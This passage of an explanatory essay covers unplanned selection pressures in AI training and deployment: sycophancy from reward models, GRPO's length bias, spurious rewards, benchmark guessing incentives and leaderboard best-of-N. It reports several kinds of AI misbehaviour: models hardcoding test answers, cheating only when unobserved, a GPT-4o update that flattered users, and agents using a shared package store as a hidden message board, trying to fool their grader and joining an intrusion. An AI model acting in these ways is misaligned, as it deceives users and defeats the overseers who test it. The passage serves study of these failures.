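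Real policy-gradient training is messier because it adjusts the model's parameters rather than a list of probabilities. A change that makes one answer more likely therefore also affects other answers and other prompts, as it did with the goblins. Training also uses a small sample of answers to each prompt, so it reinforces habits that appear in the better answers by chance and has no direct effect on habits missing from the sample.

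A drift penalty also limits the compounding. If a compliment always raises the reward by a fixed amount d, the odds of a compliment settle at the starting odds times e^(βd), however long training continues. The habit in the example would level off at 56% if βd were about 2.4. Practical algorithms also clip their updates, divide by the length of the answer or rescale the rewards, which changes the weights for reasons unrelated to how good an answer is.

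### Selection for and selection of

The covariance is the same whether a feature raises the score or merely accompanies something else that does. The philosopher Elliott Sober draws this distinction in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). Selection *for* a trait means that having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, while selection *of* a trait means only that organisms with it have higher average fitness than those without it.

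Sober illustrates the difference between "selection of" and "selection for" with a toy containing balls of different sizes and colours. *From Toys to Games* describes the toy as having four platforms with holes that get narrower towards the bottom. The philosopher Jerry Fodor retells the example with marbles and a filter that has round holes. All the round marbles are red and all the square ones are some other colour, so only red marbles get through. There is selection of redness but selection for roundness, because a round green marble would have passed and a square red one would not.

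Fodor used the example to argue that biology can have no general theory of selection-for, because what a filter selects for depends on how that particular filter works. Sober replies that how a filter works is an ordinary fact, and that biologists can model the circumstances that favour a trait. The dispute matters less for AI training, where developers can test the filter directly by changing only one feature of an answer and scoring it again.

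OpenAI's audit of the Nerdy reward compared different answers, so it shows that answers mentioning goblins scored higher but not why. The grader may have rewarded the word itself, or it may have rewarded jokes, and goblins were more common in jokier answers. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answers and rescoring them would have separated these explanations. The right fix depends on which is correct. If the grader was rewarding jokes, penalising the word would still let the reward spread other features common in jokey answers.

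Sober's distinction concerns causes, not intentions, so it doesn't match the distinction between designed and emergent pressure. A grader can select for something its developers would have rejected. Selection for a property also doesn't guarantee that the property spreads because, as Sober notes, correlations between traits affect the outcome. A grader might score shorter answers higher, all else being equal, and still make answers longer because it rewards detail more strongly.

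### Graders that prefer agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. It often increases during the stage of training meant to make a model more helpful and honest. Shapira and colleagues trace this increase to the comparisons developers use to build reward models.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first to the second. When a user has a false belief, the reward model can learn to favour agreement only from comparisons between an answer that agrees and one that corrects the user. If the reward model fits people's choices perfectly, the average score advantage of agreeing answers equals the average log-odds that people prefer them in these comparisons. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, it scores about 0.41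 higher.

A reward model can favour correction even when most raters prefer agreement in most pairs, because the average gives a lot of weight to lopsided choices. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is dreadful. In log-odds, the nine mild wins add up to about 3.65 and the one heavy loss is about −3.89, so the reward model slightly favours correction.

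Raters may favour a false answer because they find it kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Because of the second possibility, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias will be stronger when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

They did test how often existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief, either as a tentative suggestion or as a challenge to the model's first reply. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Because the answers were generated from instructions to agree or to correct, the two groups may also have differed in tone. The result is therefore firmer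 evidence that agreeing answers were sometimes selected than that they were selected for their agreement.

The researchers then drew several answers to each prompt from an ordinary fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. The same reward model can therefore make a system more truthful on some questions and more sycophantic on others, and an average over all questions could hide both changes.

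Stronger optimisation can even make agreement more common where weaker optimisation would make it rarer. For example, if every correcting answer has a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing answers have 0.5 and the remaining 1% have 5, agreement has the lower average reward, about 0.55. With weak optimisation (β = 0.1), the average weight e^(βr) is about 1.06 for agreeing answers and 1.11 for correcting ones, so agreement becomes rarer. With β = 2, the average weights are about 223 and 7.4, and the few agreeing answers with a reward of 5 come to dominate. Comparing average rewards before training would not reveal this reversal. The numbers are invented, but Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible.

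On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, sycophantic, and it began to reverse the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's specification for its models explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the training had moved the model away from the intended goal.

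The update included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had reason to use it, since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues expect the most bias when the person who rates a response also wrote the prompt, as happens with these buttons.

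OpenAI calls this an early assessment and names other changes that may have contributed, such as fresher data and the way the model used its memory of users. It published no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the shift came from that signal. The case does show that a combination of individually reasonable rewards can favour behaviour none of their designers wanted.

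One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting level. But the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector can learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### A division by length

A flawless grader would not remove every unplanned pressure, since the algorithm that turns scores into updates can introduce its own. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular method for training models to reason, provides an example. For each question it samples a group of G answers and gives each one an *advantage*, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

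Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Rᵢ is the reward for answer i. In mathematics it is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, which a program can check. Leaving out clipping, GRPO then maximises the average over questions of

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ ρᵢ,ₜ Aᵢ

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i, and ρᵢ,ₜ is the current probability of its token t divided by the probability when the model wrote it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that the factor 1/|oᵢ| creates a bias that has nothing to do with the grader.

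If two answers in a group of four are right and two are wrong, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Suppose one wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Ignoring the factor 1/G, which is the same for both, each token gets a push of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one. A longer wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token, even though it is just as wrong. Among right answers, the bias favours short ones, which get a bigger boost per token.

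DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote longer and longer answers during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth may have come from the division in GRPO. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems with GRPO and, separately, with a corrected version called Dr. GRPO. Answers grew at first under both methods, as rewards rose. They kept growing under GRPO after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO restrained the growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter without hurting performance.

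Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length. That second division creates its own bias, based on question difficulty. If four answers out of eight are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the push on every answer. If only one is right, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the division triples the push. The division therefore gives more relative weight to questions the model nearly always fails or nearly always gets right, whether or not anyone intends it.

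Researchers disagree about how much the length bias matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds the same bias and attributes much of it to training on wrong answers, since a related method gave longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong answers than on right ones alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) expects answers to grow when a model is mostly wrong and shrink when it is mostly right. But it judges the effect in GRPO to be fairly small, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance in each update. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that computes the probability ratio for a whole answer instead of for each token. Dr. GRPO has still become one of the standard fixes, and the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) teaches it alongside two others.

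The bias may have a mundane origin. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source codebases for PPO, an older algorithm, and found that all of them divide by length, although PPO's published formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining. Pretraining code packs text into blocks of a fixed size, so dividing by length means dividing by a constant, which is harmless. In reinforcement learning, answers vary in length, so the same division changes what the model learns. The reward does not depend on length, so it does not select for long answers, but length affects the update itself.

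### Rewards that contain no information

If the reward is random, its covariance with every feature of an answer is zero on average, so the formula predicts no consistent change. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found an apparent exception. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO and replaced the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse ones. They kept the other settings the same, except that the run rewarding wrong answers used only questions where the model's most common answer was wrong. The table gives the gains on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 problems, from the model's starting score of 49.4%.

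| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer out of 64 tries | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |

Some of these gains have ordinary explanations. The wrong answers were ones the model had often given, and Shao and colleagues suggest that the reward reinforced largely correct reasoning because many of them were close to the truth. An answer also had to be in a readable format to earn the reward. The coin toss has no such connection with quality, yet it still worked when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or even 0.1%. It had no effect when the chance was zero, because identical rewards give GRPO nothing to learn from.

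The researchers looked for something the training might be amplifying, and noticed that the model often wrote Python code as it reasoned. It couldn't run the code, and it made up the output. Before training, 65% of its answers included such code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Random rewards eventually raised that share to 95.6%.

They then tested whether code contributed to the improvement. Forcing the untrained model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, while the same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, by 21.6 points. Withholding the reward from answers that contained Python removed the benefit of rewarding the right format, but on MATH-500 it did not remove the benefit of rewarding wrong answers. Code therefore explains only part of the improvement. If accuracy had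 stayed the same both for answers with code and for answers without it, the rise in code use from 65% to 95.6% of answers would have added only about 10 of the 21.4 points.

Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards favour code because of clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. The algorithm makes several updates from each batch of answers and tracks ρ, the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the batch was generated. Once ρ leaves a set band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, GRPO ignores any push that would take it further out. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes cancel on average while ρ is inside the band. Above the band only downward pushes count, and below it only upward ones, so clipping tends to move the token's probability back towards its starting value.

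This does not hold for tokens that the model already strongly prefers. If a token starts at a probability of 0.85, the top of the band is 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, and no probability can exceed 1. The token can leave the band only by falling below it, so on average clipping only pushes its probability up. A token that starts at 0.5 can leave the band in either direction, so it gets no such upward push. Random rewards may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tended to do, which for Qwen2.5-Math included writing code.

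When Shao and colleagues disabled clipping, in three different ways, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model. Some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed. This kind of drift can change a model a great deal, but it has no consistent direction, so it isn't a selection pressure. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the 2025 version of the paper, but presented clipping as the explanation in the revised version of February 2026.

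The example of the token at 0.85 comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). Wu, Zhang and colleagues accept that clipping amplifies existing preferences but think that these preferences were memorised answers. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, both scored zero. Qwen had evidently seen much of MATH-500 in pretraining.

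Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and inverting the correct rewards made performance collapse. These results are strong evidence that the gains on MATH-500 did not reflect a general improvement in mathematics. They are weaker evidence against the code explanation, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new, and the researchers also had to use a graded reward instead of a simple 1 or 0.

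The starting score may also have been misleading. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much better without the standard chat template, the fixed text that developers put around a question. Liu and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 50.6% on MATH-500 with Qwen's template and 69.0% with no template. Training with random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, from 49.4% to 70.8%, which is close to the untrained model's score with no template. The studies used somewhat different settings, but random rewards seem to have mostly recovered an ability that the template had suppressed.

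Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to be a useful learning signal, and that clipping mainly makes the model's outputs less varied, which does not by itself improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen's training data can't explain. Shao and colleagues had found that Llama models gained little from such rewards or got worse. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), considers the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

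The prompts seem to matter even when they contain no question. *Probe with Participation Trophies* describes random-reward training on strings of random tokens, with or without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The results differed sharply between the two conditions in OLMo-2, Qwen and Llama models. An instruction can bring out a useful habit, which random updates may then reinforce by chance.

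Whichever explanation is right, a higher score after training does not show that the model learned anything from the reward. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running the same training with a meaningless reward as a control. The control measures how much of the gain comes from the algorithm and the starting model alone, and developers can attribute the rest to their reward.

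### When several solutions score equally well

Even with a perfect grader and an update rule that has no hidden divisions, many solutions earn full marks, and the inductive bias of training influences which one it finds. People often describe the inductive bias as a bias towards simple solutions, although "simple" can mean several things, such as having small parameters or being easy for a given architecture to compute.

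A two-parameter version of the red-door problem shows how this works. A model has to output 1 when it sees a door, and every door in training is red. Its output is a × (door) + b × (red). The door input is 1 for a door, and the red input is 2 for anything red because redness is easier to detect. In training the output is always a + 2b, so any values with a + 2b = 1 are perfect. The model relies only on the door input if a = 1 and b = 0, and only on the red input if a = 0 and b = 0.5.

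Starting from zero, gradient descent changes b twice as fast as a, because the output is twice as sensitive to b. It stops at a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, which is the perfect solution with the smallest sum of squared parameters. Four fifths of the output comes from redness. The model outputs 0.2 for a blue door and 0.8 for a red object that isn't a door. The training objective was correct for every example, and nobody chose to make the model rely on colour.

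Some researchers would call this a *prior* and not a pressure. The word comes from Bayesian statistics, where a prior is what one believes before seeing the evidence. Shao and colleagues use it for behaviours that a model favours before reinforcement learning begins, and *Checking the Checkers* uses it in much the same way. The idealised formula for reinforcement learning makes the comparison exact. For two answers a and b,

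log odds after training = log odds before training + β(r(a) − r(b))

The first term on the right is the prior, and the second is the pressure from the reward. If the two answers earn the same reward, the second term is zero and the odds don't change, however strong the optimisation. As β grows, a difference in reward counts for more, while the prior term stays the same.

The two-parameter model behaves the same way once it has a perfect score. If it starts at a = 1 and b = 0, relying only on doors, the error is zero and gradient descent leaves it there. How easily redness is detected affects where a model ends up if it starts elsewhere, but does not move a model away from a solution that already works.

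This changes if the developers add weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters. The solution that relies only on doors has a sum of squares of 1, while the one that relies mostly on redness has 0.2. Even a small penalty will therefore move the model slowly from the first towards the second, with almost no change in its training score. The developers probably added the penalty to make training more stable or to help the model generalise, without choosing the shift towards colour. That shift is an emergent selection pressure in the full sense because it keeps strengthening a behaviour for as long as training lasts.

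Different training data can determine the values of a and b. Adding a single blue door to the training set requires a = 1, which together with a + 2b = 1 forces b to be 0. A better reward can't do this, because the reward was never wrong.

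## What selection takes place outside the training algorithm?

A company rarely releases the first model it trains. It tries many versions, keeps a few and puts one on the market, where customers choose between it and its rivals. The successful models then influence how developers build the next generation. This selection happens without gradients, but it can strengthen behaviour nobody chose, just as a flawed reward can.

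### Testing, discarding and trying again

Before a release, developers test checkpoints, reject some, change the data or the reward, and train again, a process called *developer iteration*. The tests often use evidence that played no part in training, such as separate evaluations, inspections of the model's internal computations, or the staff's impressions after working with it. OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update a few days after its release was also developer iteration.

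As developers iterate on a model, they can select against behaviour that the reward reinforces. Suppose a coding model earns reward whenever its program passes the tests, and it sometimes passes them by hardcoding the expected answers. Training reinforces the hardcoding, but if developers notice it, they will discard the checkpoint or fix the reward, so hardcoding makes the model less likely to be released.

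Selecting models by testing them only works on behaviour that the tests detect. Suppose 20% of a company's candidate models are honest, 60% cheat openly, and 20% cheat carefully, meaning only when nobody seems to be checking. A test passes 95% of the honest models, 95% of the careful cheats and 10% of the open cheats. Of the models that pass, about 43% are honest, 43% cheat carefully and 14% cheat openly. The shares of honest models and careful cheats have both more than doubled. Running the same test again would remove most of the remaining open cheats but still leave one careful cheat for every honest model.

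Repeatedly adjusting the training set-up until a model passes a test adds another risk. If a bad set-up has a 5% chance of producing a model that passes, a team that tries 20 bad set-ups has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass. Because the team kept searching for a model that passes, the test has in effect become part of the training objective and is no longer independent evidence about the model.

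*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) compares models that behave well only when tested with the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. By Ferrara's definition, an AI system has a defeat device if some feature of its input distinguishes tests from real use, its behaviour changes with that feature, nobody has declared this change, and the change improves the test result. An engineer can build a defeat device, or it can arise in training.

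A model can only behave like this if it can recognise tests. Ferrara cites an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at this task, where 0.5 is chance. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, it would rate the test transcript as more test-like 83% of the time. The experiment doesn't show how the model acquired this ability. Developers' repeated testing might have selected for it, or the training data might just have included a lot of text about AI evaluations.

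### Offering a reward for bad behaviour

Some AI safety researchers propose a more revealing check called an *honest test*, in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless and see whether it accepts.

Three models could behave equally well in ordinary training for different reasons. The first acts to get reward, so it should accept the offer, even if it expects the developers to respond by trying to train that tendency away. The second does what its developers intend and refuses. The third is trying to get deployed, and it also refuses because accepting would hurt its chances. Accepting is therefore evidence that a model seeks reward, but refusing doesn't show which of the other two motives it has. A company that discarded every model that accepted would be selecting for both kinds that refuse.

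The offer has to be believable, because even a reward-seeking model may refuse one that looks like a trap. The developers also have to keep their word for later offers to be credible. Giving the reward in a real training run would strengthen the bad behaviour, so it would make sense to run the test on a copy of the model and delete the copy afterwards. Honest tests seem to be more a proposal than an established practice so far.

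### Exams that reward guessing

Developers use benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, to choose checkpoints and advertise releases. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this scoring rewards models for inventing answers.

Suppose a model's best guess has probability p of being right. The expected scores are

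guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

decline: 0

If wrong and declined answers both score zero, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that can answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly and declines the rest scores 60. A second model answers the same 60 correctly but guesses on the other 40, gets 10 of them right, and scores 70. It ranks higher even though it made 30 false statements and the first model made none.

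The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a level of confidence stated in the question. The expected score for guessing becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.5 a mistake costs one point, and the second model's score falls from 70 to 40. With t at 0.9 it costs nine points. Stating t in the instructions matters because a model can then adjust to it. If the penalty is hidden, there is no single right amount of caution, and developers will disagree about whether the scoring is fair.

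Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined graded answers as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a scale, but admitting ignorance may still score below a fair answer that contains some made-up details. Adding a few specialised tests for false statements would therefore do little, since a cautious model would still score lower on the other benchmarks. The paper contrasts this with the overuse of "Certainly" to open an answer. A single test can correct that habit because dropping the word has almost no effect on other benchmark scores, and the same was presumably true of the goblins.

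This argument is about which strategy scores best, and it doesn't measure how much benchmarks have changed any model. Benchmarks also aren't the original source of false answers, since Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining produces errors even on error-free text. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Benchmarks help to explain why later training hasn't removed the problem. The same scoring is also used inside the training algorithm, where reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers often gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else.

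Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, makes the same point about the incentives of models "and the labs training them". It says that trying something that may fail can be useful in some work, such as coding, but that a model should never make up facts. In November 2025 it introduced AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics whose main score penalises wrong answers. All but three of the models it tested were more likely to answer a difficult question falsely than correctly.

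The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses on questions it can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, for OpenAI's models at maximum effort, this rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

These figures don't show what caused the fall. OpenAI may have changed the rewards, the checks before release, or both. A low rate is also not impressive by itself, because a model could reach 0% by declining every question. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list of evaluations, at 1%.

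### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, ranks models by public vote. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and pick the better answer. The site converts the votes into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry model. A high ranking brings publicity and can determine which of several finished candidates a company releases.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a study of two million votes and 243 models, found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as they disclose.

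In a test of the tactic, two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies or groups in between. The gap between the copies was due to chance, as each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 11 points. On average, the better of two identical copies will then score about 6 points too high, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high.

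Real candidates also differ, which increases the gain. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both finalists in the company's own tests, scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated testing more versions, but their paper reports inconsistent results. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from twenty.

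Picking the highest-scoring of several identical copies of a model inflates its score without selecting any behaviour. If the versions differ, releasing the one with the most votes favours whatever made voters prefer it, which may be accuracy or a chatty tone. Singh and colleagues found some evidence that voters' tastes are peculiar to the Arena. When they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

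Ferrara recounts that one version Meta tested, Llama-4 Maverick Experimental, briefly ranked second on the leaderboard in April 2025, but Meta released a different Llama-4 Maverick to the public. The voters had therefore helped to select a model that the public didn't receive. LMArena responded that Meta had not interpreted the leaderboard's policy as LMArena expected, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and revised its rules.

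### Does AI development meet the conditions for natural selection?

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later generations must retain some of the variation, and the differences must affect how much each individual or trait propagates. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can apply to ideas, companies or software.

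In *Evolutionary Pressures*, a section of his textbook on AI safety, Dan Hendrycks argues that AI development is likely to meet all three conditions for natural selection. He expects AI systems to vary because customers want different things and because a group of varied models tends to be more accurate than a single one. Later systems will retain traits of earlier ones because developers copy desirable behaviour or train new systems to imitate it. Developers will also make more copies of models that seem more useful.

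The textbook draws the stronger conclusion from this that "selfish" systems will emerge by default. A system is selfish in this sense if it promotes its own propagation at the expense of others, whether or not it has feelings. Animals can evolve to make sacrifices for relatives because relatives share their genes. According to the textbook, selection among pieces of information has no similar mechanism and tends to produce selfishness.

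An obvious objection is that developers breed models deliberately, and *The Selfish Machine* compares AI development to domestication for this reason. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's three conditions: dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Many breeds are nevertheless friendly and obedient because breeders chose dogs with those traits. The conditions establish that some traits will spread, but which ones spread depends on how variants are selected for copying. For AI, this still depends mostly on people's decisions about what to train, buy and imitate.

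Deliberate breeding doesn't guarantee good results, however. Breeders can select only for traits they can see, and they sometimes prefer traits that are bad for the animal. Customers may keep using a flattering model for similar reasons. Hendrycks's argument therefore seems strongest where buyers and developers can't easily tell a useful model from one that only seems useful, or where systems begin to spread without anyone deciding that they should.

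### Simulated populations

Several 2026 papers use mathematical models to work out what such selection would favour. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies selection by safety tests. Each "model" in the simulation is a collection of beliefs, not a language model. Each belief has two numbers, one for its true value to the world and one for how good it looks on a test. Models with higher test scores leave more descendants. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm.

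When the two numbers are drawn at random from bell curves with correlation ρ, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

which is 25% if the test is unrelated to true value and about 10% if the correlation is 0.8. Selection on an unrelated test raised the share to about 35%, while a perfect test eliminated deceptive beliefs. Neither result is surprising, since selection on a score can only favour harmful beliefs to the extent that they score well.

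In a more complex version, beliefs came from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. Only 10% of beliefs were drawn from the deceptive cluster, but the final share of deceptive beliefs was about 32%, which Eicher calls troubling. The 10% figure leaves out some beliefs from the neutral cluster that also count as deceptive, because that cluster lies close to zero on both scales. Part of the apparent increase was therefore probably there from the beginning.

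Eicher tested three remedies for deception. Gradually improving the evaluators' ability to recognise true value reduced deception but lowered test scores. Changing the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' true value. Randomly changing beliefs between generations, to represent things like new fine-tuning data, raised test scores the most. Only the combination of all three reduced deception and raised true value without lowering scores. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

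Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use theory to ask when AI systems would evolve to help people. In their model, helping costs a system a fraction c of the resources it could have used to make copies. Occasionally a shared failure, such as a fault in common infrastructure, strikes every copy in a lineage, and people may restore the copies that helped them. Helping then works like insurance. If a failure strikes in a fraction p of generations, the share of helpful actions that maximises long-run growth is at most

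p/c

With a failure in 2% of generations and a cost of 10%, that is 20%. Reaching this limit requires people to identify helpful systems perfectly and systems to be unable to repair themselves. The share can fall to zero if people restore systems indiscriminately or the systems become good enough at recovering alone. (The formula assumes that people offer restoration and no other reward.)

### When a stronger penalty backfires

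People can also restrict systems they judge to be unhelpful, for example by withholding computing power. Lo and Zhao compare four types of system under such a penalty. A self-directed type ignores people's interests, and a compliant type really helps. A "display" type pays to look helpful, and an "escape" type pays to spread through channels people don't control. Without shared failures or rewards, the types grow each generation in proportion to

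self-directed: 1 − (1 − ε)π

compliant: (1 − c)(1 − επ)

display: 1 − c_D

escape: 1 − c_E

π is the penalty, as a fraction of a system's copies, and ε is how often evaluators misjudge a system. The costs of helping, display and escape are c, c_D and c_E. In the paper's example, ε and c are both 0.10, c_D is 0.15 and c_E is 0.20. Selection favours the type with the highest number in each row of the table.

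| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Real compliance does best only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. Below that range, systems do better by accepting the penalty than by helping. Above it, the display type, which only looks helpful, does better than real compliance. It avoids the penalty altogether in this model, while evaluators wrongly penalise a tenth of the compliant systems, and a harsh penalty makes those mistakes more damaging.

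The upper limit therefore exists because evaluators sometimes penalise compliant systems by mistake. If the effort required stayed the same, an error rate below about 5.6% would let compliance win even under the maximum penalty. But if display took less effort than real help, no penalty would favour compliance, because a compliant system would grow more slowly than a display system even if evaluators never penalised it by mistake.

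Lo and Zhao also find that compliance can disappear once controls end. Suppose people no longer favour helpful systems, fully helpful systems reproduce 5% less than self-directed ones in each AI generation, and AI goes through 50 generations in one human generation. The ratio of fully helpful to self-directed systems then falls to about 8% of its starting value. These results are precise, but they depend on penalties and error rates that nobody has measured. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as "theoretical conditions" and acknowledge that real selection passes through the organisations that develop AI, which the model leaves out.

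Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) show in *Alignment by Socialization* that selection among copies can favour behaviour that would be a poor choice for any one copy. In their example, the environment rewards finishing a task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. All copies in a generation face the same conditions, and only those that chose the rewarded action leave descendants. A single copy does best by always pursuing the task, but a lineage whose members all do so dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct.

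If a fraction f of the copies pursues the task, the lineage's long-run growth depends on

0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)

which is greatest when 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), or f = 0.8. The best lineage divides its copies 80 to 20, although each copy then has only a 68% chance of making the right choice (0.8² + 0.2²). This result depends on the harsh assumption that a wrong choice leaves no descendants. A company that saves a model's parameters can make more copies of it whatever its deployed copies did.

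The paper also considers agents that learn from experience how to weigh the task against the rule. With enough experience, they match what the environment rewards, but later training that rewards only the task can undo this. The reversal takes longer if the agents have had more experience with the rule, and is easier if their memory is limited. Brennan and colleagues found that memory and the choice of training target also mattered in small neural networks. They do not take this as proof that large language models work the same way.

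### Ideas that spread between agents

Selection can also act on text. Suppose that many copies of a model read and write notes in a shared memory store. A note that agents tend to repeat will spread and influence more of their actions than one they don't repeat. This could change the agents' behaviour within hours, without changing any parameters. If developers later train on the agents' transcripts, the note's content can enter the parameters as well, by the same route as the goblins in reused answers.

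Agents have created such a channel for themselves. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI placed roughly 1,200 agents in separate computing environments and gave each a cybersecurity task. Brennan and colleagues recount that the agents found an internal store of software packages that all of them could reach, and used it as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the activity aimed to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded the agents. It also found cases of refusal, restraint and help that didn't benefit the helper.

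The incident shows that ideas could have spread widely among the agents, but it doesn't show that selection determined which ones spread. Brennan and colleagues say it doesn't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour. In 2025, the chatbot Grok adopted a persona called MechaHitler. This may be another example of an idea spreading through text that a model reads and adds to, but that explanation is speculative.

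To find evidence of selection, researchers would need a record of which messages the agents copied or acted on, and a way to find out why. For instance, they could post the same suggestion in several wordings and count how often agents repeated each wording. They would also need a comparison group that couldn't read the board, because agents running on the same parameters may well arrive at the same idea separately.

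## How weak can an unplanned pressure be and still change a model?

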